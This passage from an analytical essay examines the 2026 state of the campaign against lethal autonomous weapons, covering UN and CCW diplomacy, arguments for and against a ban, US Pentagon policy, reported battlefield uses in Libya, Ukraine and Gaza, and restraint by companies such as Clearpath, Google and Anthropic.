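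Thöni called the deal a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. Verity Coyle, Human Rights Watch's deputy arms director, called it "disappointing", and Stop Killer Robots complained of "a watered-down mandate that fails to chart a clear path" to binding law. The Red Cross committee said that states had missed an opportunity, though it was somewhat encouraged by how many had spoken in favour of negotiations. A diplomat from a country that wants new law gave Reuters what seems a fair assessment: the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

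The conference also left states unable to meet the UN's own deadline. In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, who heads the Red Cross committee, jointly urged governments to finish negotiating a binding instrument by 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations rather than concluding them, but states have missed both targets. By the time the conference opened, Guterres was asking delegates only to move towards negotiating, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’* (2026).

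### Why the landmine strategy did not transfer

The consensus rule lets a few states stop a treaty, but it doesn't explain why they want to, or why the campaign has been unable to shift them when earlier campaigns succeeded. CCW members banned blinding lasers in 1995, under the same rule and before any army had used them in war. When members agreed in 1996 only to restrict landmines, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the CCW, and 122 states signed one in Ottawa in December 1997.

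Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, the political scientists who in 2020 criticised the campaign for copying earlier strategies, compared it with these two cases. They argue mainly that landmines and blinding lasers are objects, whereas autonomy is a function. A government can list its mines, destroy them and carry on much as before, but it would find it harder to give up a function that may be present in a missile battery, a drone or a ship, and that its armed forces expect to rely on more. Mines and blinding lasers also had limited military value by the time states banned them. And landmines had left many thousands of amputees, while in 2012 the killer robots campaign was warning about weapons that hardly existed.

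Rosert and Sauer also noted that autonomous weapons had no state willing to lead as Canada had. This is less true now. Austria has led the Assembly's resolutions, seven governments put their names to a treaty plan in November, and six co-sponsored a New York forum in September at which ministers called for negotiations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). But in 1996 Canada set a date and invited others to sign, and none of these governments has done the equivalent.

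The two researchers recommended that the campaign base its case on human dignity, demand human control instead of a ban on a category of weapon, and challenge the consensus rule.

The argument from human dignity appeals to some opponents of autonomous weapons because the more familiar argument, that machines will kill the wrong people, weakens if machines improve. The campaign has partly adopted this reasoning by demanding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, however accurate those weapons become. The International Committee of the Red Cross reasons in the same way, and its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that the ethical problem is "not something that you can fix with better technology". But the dignity argument has had little influence on the drafting in Geneva, where states have discussed almost nothing but the laws of war, and there has been more scope to raise it in New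 York.

The campaign had begun to move towards human control before the article appeared, and has moved further since. The advice on this point seems to have been good, since human control is the part of the campaign's programme that the September text includes. But the campaign never stopped calling for prohibitions, and opponents have kept those out.

The campaign has done least about the consensus rule. In an August 2026 briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) told governments that they would have a procedural option if the conference could not agree on a mandate for a protocol. Its allies instead kept to consensus and lowered their demands. That may have been sensible, because a mandate forced through against Russia and the United States would have bound neither country, but it also meant that opponents faced few consequences for blocking.

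### The case against a ban

The opponents have arguments that do not depend on protecting their own arsenals. The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman set out an early and influential version of these arguments in 2013, a few months after *Losing Humanity* was published.

Opponents of a ban argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. An army may not use a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, or launch an attack that would do excessive harm to civilians, and neither rule makes an exception for machines. States also have to review new weapons for legality. Using an autonomous weapon in a city is already illegal if it cannot meet these standards there, and opponents saw little that a ban would add where a weapon can meet them, such as on the open sea. They also argued that a state remains responsible for what its forces do, even if no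 individual soldier can be convicted.

Anderson and Waxman also expected autonomy to arrive in small steps, as software took over one task after another, with no clear moment at which a permitted weapon became a forbidden one. This makes a ban very hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles but cannot tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for an operator's approval. Governments that obeyed a ban would then be at a disadvantage against those that broke it.

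Opponents of a ban make the campaign most uncomfortable when they argue that autonomous weapons may kill fewer civilians. Machines do not panic or take revenge, and they can hold their fire when a frightened soldier would shoot, even if they risk being destroyed. If that is right, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. The United States made a similar claim in its November paper and added that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

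Human Rights Watch still argues, as it did in *Losing Humanity*, that applying the laws of war requires human judgement, and it doubts that programmers can determine in advance whether a particular attack would do excessive harm. It also argues that a treaty can work by making a weapon disreputable. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, but countries have largely complied with it.

The laser example is weaker than it looks, because few armies wanted to blind soldiers with lasers, and a purpose-built blinding weapon would be easier to recognise than a change in software. The opponents have the stronger argument on verification. Their claim about civilian lives is harder to judge. It may be true of a weapon that attacks warships but false of one that looks for fighters in a crowded street, and it depends on how armies choose to use the technology as well as what it can do. The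 claim is a good objection to banning all autonomous weapons, but a much weaker one to the campaign's present demand, which would leave many of them legal under restrictions.

States that say existing law suffices should have little objection to a binding protocol if the limits on targets, time and area in the September text merely spell out what they must already do. The United States answers that treaties are slow to amend while the technology changes quickly. That worry is reasonable for detailed technical rules but less convincing for a short list of prohibitions. Some governments may simply want to avoid committing themselves.

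### A treaty without the major powers

In November 2022 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic proposed that willing states stop waiting for the CCW and negotiate a treaty either at an independent conference, as states had done for landmines and cluster munitions, or in talks convened by the General Assembly. In either case, a majority could decide the text. After the November 2026 conference, The News International reported that some observers and former military officers wanted states to be ready to consider a process outside the CCW.

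Such a treaty could contain the prohibitions that states have been unable to agree on in Geneva. It could stop its members from making or exporting the weapons, give campaigners a standard to hold other governments to, and perhaps make banks and suppliers wary. The landmine treaty had similar effects well beyond its members. The United States never joined but has used almost no anti-personnel mines since 1991.

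A treaty made without the countries that matter most for these weapons could not bind them. Japan's government has argued that rules will be effective only if the states with advanced technology take part. Its position is understandable, because China abstained in October's First Committee vote, and Russia and North Korea voted no. If Japan joined a treaty without these neighbours, it would accept limits that they had refused.

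Another problem is that a treaty negotiated soon would probably begin with countries that were not going to build many autonomous weapons. Britain, France and Germany joined the landmine treaty at the start, so it bound some serious military powers even though the United States, Russia and China did not join. Judging by what they said in Geneva, none of those three European states is ready to support a binding ban on autonomous weapons.

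The landmine precedent has looked less secure since 2025, when Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty and Ukraine said it was suspending its obligations. All six border Russia, which never joined. The treaty has not failed, since the great majority of members have stayed and members have together destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. But the departures suggest that countries are most likely to abandon a ban when a dangerous neighbour has not joined it. Armies in that position also now have the strongest reasons to want autonomous weapons, and they are likely to value them more than mines.

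A separate treaty therefore seems more useful for setting a standard than for disarming anyone soon. If its supporters start before 2028, opponents can accuse them of abandoning the Geneva process they agreed to in November. But if they wait for the expert group's report and it recommends no protocol, the CCW's next review conference is not due until 2031.

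## Whether the campaign has changed what armies and companies do

Armies can change their conduct without joining a treaty, as the United States did with landmines. Campaigners hope for something similar with autonomous weapons. They would call it a norm, meaning a shared expectation about proper conduct.

People use the word "norm" for at least three things. Governments may repeat a phrase about human control in speeches and UN texts, write rules for their own forces, or go without a weapon they would otherwise have had. Repeating a phrase commits a government to almost nothing, and a rule commits it to little if it can waive the rule. Going without a weapon is therefore the best evidence that a norm has taken hold.

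### Two theories of how norms form

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink argued that a norm spreads slowly until about a third of states have adopted it. Until then, campaigners have to persuade governments one by one. After that, governments join because their neighbours have and because staying out starts to look disreputable. One of their examples was the landmine ban, which about 60 states backed in May 1997 and twice as many signed that December.

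If we count states that support a binding instrument, the norm on autonomous weapons passed the one-third mark in December 2021, with 67 states. Support nearly doubled afterwards, as the theory predicts, but then it stalled. Finnemore and Sikkink also thought that some states matter more than others, because a norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. Few of the countries that lead in building autonomous weapons want a treaty on them. A government can also support a treaty without adopting any rule for its own forces, so the count may not measure how many states have adopted the norm, as the theory requires.

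Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018) that armies settle how much human involvement counts as normal through the way they design, test and operate weapons. Air defence crews, for example, have for decades supervised automatic systems that pick out and shoot at incoming missiles, with perhaps a few seconds to object. If nobody complains, this becomes an accepted form of human control, regardless of what diplomats say.

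If Finnemore and Sikkink are right, language that enough governments repeat should eventually change their weapons, whereas Bode and Huelss's theory predicts that the weapons will change what the language means.

### Control or judgment

Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013, in a paper on British policy. It was a clever choice because it was hard for governments to oppose, and diplomats in Geneva were using it within about a year. But CCW members never agreed on the full phrase. Their guiding principles of 2019 referred to "human-machine interaction" instead. By 2025 the expert group's drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the text adopted in September 2026 kept both "judgement" and "control".

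The term "judgment" comes from the United States, where the Pentagon has required since November 2012 that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording came five months before Article 36's paper, so it can't have been a reply to it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), judgment here means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require anyone to control it by hand. In a 2018 paper, the US government said that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the kind of war and the task.

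Suppose a commander sends out a weapon to destroy any tank it finds in a certain valley during the next hour. The commander has exercised judgment by choosing the valley, the hour and the type of target, and by considering whether civilians are likely to be there. Meaningful control would also require someone to know what the weapon might mistake for a tank, and probably to be able to call it off. If a text calls for both control and judgment, each side can interpret it as supporting its own standard.

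The United States also promoted its approach outside Geneva. In November 2023 the State Department issued a political declaration on the military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed a year later (Congressional Research Service). These states commit to keeping military AI within a responsible human chain of command and to being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and does not prohibit any weapon. Pressure for a treaty may have led Washington to offer this milder alternative, but the only evidence is that it presented a first version in February 2023, the same month as the Latin American communiqué from Belén.

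The latest statement of this kind is even vaguer. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, 2026). No written statement from the talks included this agreement. In its account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). An officer who approves a list of targets drawn up by software is "involved", so both armies could honour Bessent's version without changing much.

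### The Pentagon's own rules

The American wording comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. According to Breaking Defense, Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, signed it on 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*. The timing was almost certainly a coincidence, because a large bureaucracy cannot draft and approve such a policy in two days. Human Rights Watch had been working on its report since the spring, so officials could have heard of it, but there is no evidence that they changed anything as a result.

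The Federation of American Scientists noted that, unlike the campaign, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, had urged the department that summer to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions". The directive dealt mainly with accidents, such as a malfunction or a jammed signal that leads a weapon to hit something its operators did not intend to hit.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not prohibit developing or using them, according to the Congressional Research Service, although many news reports have called it a ban. It sorts weapons by the operator's role: a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, a human-supervised one chooses its own targets but can be stopped by the operator, and a fully autonomous one needs no further intervention. Tests must show that the weapons it covers stay within the time and area the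 commander intended, and otherwise break off or ask for instructions. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three before it enters service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for "urgent military need", but a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart, ethical principles and a working group to guide programmes through the review, but Breaking Defense reported that it added no major new limits. By 2019, seven years after the directive took effect, no weapon had needed the senior review. Nobody may have proposed a weapon that would require it, or designers may have kept an operator in the process to avoid the paperwork. If designers did so, the directive restrained the Pentagon a little, but the credit would belong to its own lawyers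 and engineers.

On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive by 3 September and to review it every year. The rewrite was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed what it should contain. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force.

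Members of Congress have defended the directive, but mostly for reasons other than the campaign's. Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter of 12 June that hasty changes could cause friendly fire and civilian deaths, and could lose the United States access to foreign bases (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). Two days earlier, a Senate committee had approved a bill that would write the review process into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) explains that the bill would also require human supervision, a means of stopping each system, and records of how the system selected its targets. But the bill largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang attributes the Senate's interest to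 unease about the Trump administration's changes and does not mention the campaign.

### Weapons that may already attack on their own

Human Rights Watch called for a pre-emptive ban on killer robots in 2012, but at least one weapon that fits the usual definition had already been in service for years. Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy, a loitering munition that is a cross between a drone and a missile, in the late 1980s. Soldiers launch it towards an area where they expect enemy radars, and it circles until it detects a type of radar signal stored in its memory. It then dives on the source and explodes, without anyone approving that particular strike. Israel sold the Harpy to several countries, including China, well before 2012.

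So a ban on all weapons that select and attack targets by themselves would not have been pre-emptive. It is more defensible to call a ban pre-emptive if it covers only weapons that target people, which worried the campaign most. A Harpy homes in on radar signals, which usually come from military equipment, whereas a weapon that attacks people has to distinguish fighters from civilians. The campaign's later demand reflects this difference better than its first one did.

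It is much harder to establish whether anyone has used a weapon of that kind. A drone that can either select its own target or let an operator select it leaves the same wreckage in both cases. In March 2021 a UN panel that monitored the arms embargo on Libya reported that government forces there had pursued retreating troops a year earlier with drones and with autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish quadcopter. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not show that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target on that occasion, or that one had killed anybody. The manufacturer said that an operator has to select the target.

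Ukraine has produced a similar dispute. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that surfaced in June 2026. He said that in about mid-2024, ten drones near Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers with onboard AI and killed some of them, with no human decision to attack. Ukraine has not confirmed this. Officially, it fields no such weapons and forbids AI in the final stage of an interception. If its forces obey that rule, Ukraine is the closest example here of a country at war accepting a military disadvantage for the sake of restraint. But there is no better evidence of compliance than of a breach. According to the article, drones without a data link may leave no video or operator's log for investigators to check.

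Most of the AI in Ukrainian drones helps an operator to navigate or recognise a target. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why armies want drones to do more on their own. Drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, and a single mission with a small piloted drone can require three to six people. If jamming breaks the radio link, the drone is usually lost. An army that lets the drone finish the attack itself needs fewer people and loses fewer drones to jamming.

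Russia may have gone furthest. Bondar and Mande call its V2U drone "fully autonomous", which would mean that it finds and attacks targets without a human decision. But they contradict themselves, writing in one place that nobody has fielded complete autonomy and in another that Russia is already fielding it. The safest reading is that Russia has used a drone capable of such attacks, but there is no public proof of how often it attacks on its own. Reporters and campaigners also disagree about Ukraine and Gaza. According to NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), humans still control the AI-assisted weapons there remotely, while campaigners cited by Stanciuc say that armies have already tested or used killer robots in both places.

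The best-documented case in Gaza is software that advises people. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, reported that a system of that name had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His intelligence sources said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts check each target. If Abraham's sources are right, a human made every decision to attack, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, but few people would call 20 seconds meaningful control. Bode and Huelss warned about this kind of practice.

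The usual definitions also have a gap, because people tend to apply them to the drone or missile rather than to the software that directs it. Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon's definition to cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would be an improvement, but the definition would still exclude Lavender because an officer approved each name.

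There is little public evidence about China's newest weapons. *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, a newsletter article, mentions AI-powered drones at a military parade in September 2025, but their appearance there does not show what they do without an operator.

The United States has not said whether it has developed lethal autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal reports that in current American practice, AI may find and rank targets, but a person decides whether to attack. Planned spending suggests larger ambitions. The Pentagon set up its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million and requested about $54 billion for fiscal year 2027, according to CSIS.

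Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Stanciuc writes that the Pentagon set it up in October, but it does not really exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that sets targets of a nominee for commander by 7 January and a first operational capability by 1 October 2027. A new command of this type needs legislation, although according to the memo Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The command's task, according to the memo, is to build "unmanned capabilities" cheaply and in large numbers. Many unmanned weapons have remote pilots, so the command's name does not prove that it will field weapons that choose their own targets.

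No government is known to have scrapped or cancelled an autonomous weapon and cited the norm as its reason. Such restraint could be hard to detect, because armies rarely announce what they have decided not to build. But the known programmes are growing, and where armies still keep a person in charge, caution about unreliable technology explains that at least as well as the campaign does.

### What companies gave up

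The campaign's clearest effect on a company was small and came early, in August 2014, when Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian manufacturer, promised not to build killer robots and endorsed the campaign. The company accepted that it might lose revenue as a result, but it kept selling other robots to armed forces.

In 2018, more than 50 AI researchers threatened to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a laboratory with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems. KAIST's president replied that it would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control", and the researchers called off the boycott. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from a policy paper that Article 36 had published five years earlier. KAIST denied that it had ever planned such weapons, so the commitment may not have changed its plans.

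Google's case is better known but has a weaker link to the campaign. In the spring of 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it promised not to design AI for weapons. ICRAC, one of the campaign's founders, had published an open letter supporting the employees, but only after their protest had begun. Google's principles mentioned neither the campaign nor a treaty. In February 2025 Google dropped the promise, and its executives wrote about global competition for leadership in AI. Maven had meanwhile continued with other contractors. According to CSIS, the Pentagon made Maven's successor, the Maven Smart System, a permanent programme in March 2026.

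Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, faced harsher consequences for its refusal. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then blacklisted it as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Anthropic's refusal is the clearest example discussed here of a company or state showing restraint at its own expense, but Liang's account does not connect it to the campaign. Anthropic's reasoning also differed from the campaign's argument about human dignity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that today's models were not reliable enough for such weapons, and accepted that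 fully autonomous weapons might one day prove necessary for national defence.

The June memorandum that ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09 also bars suppliers from withdrawing a deployed model from military use on their own initiative, even over safety concerns. A company that objects to autonomous weapons now has to do so before it delivers its model.
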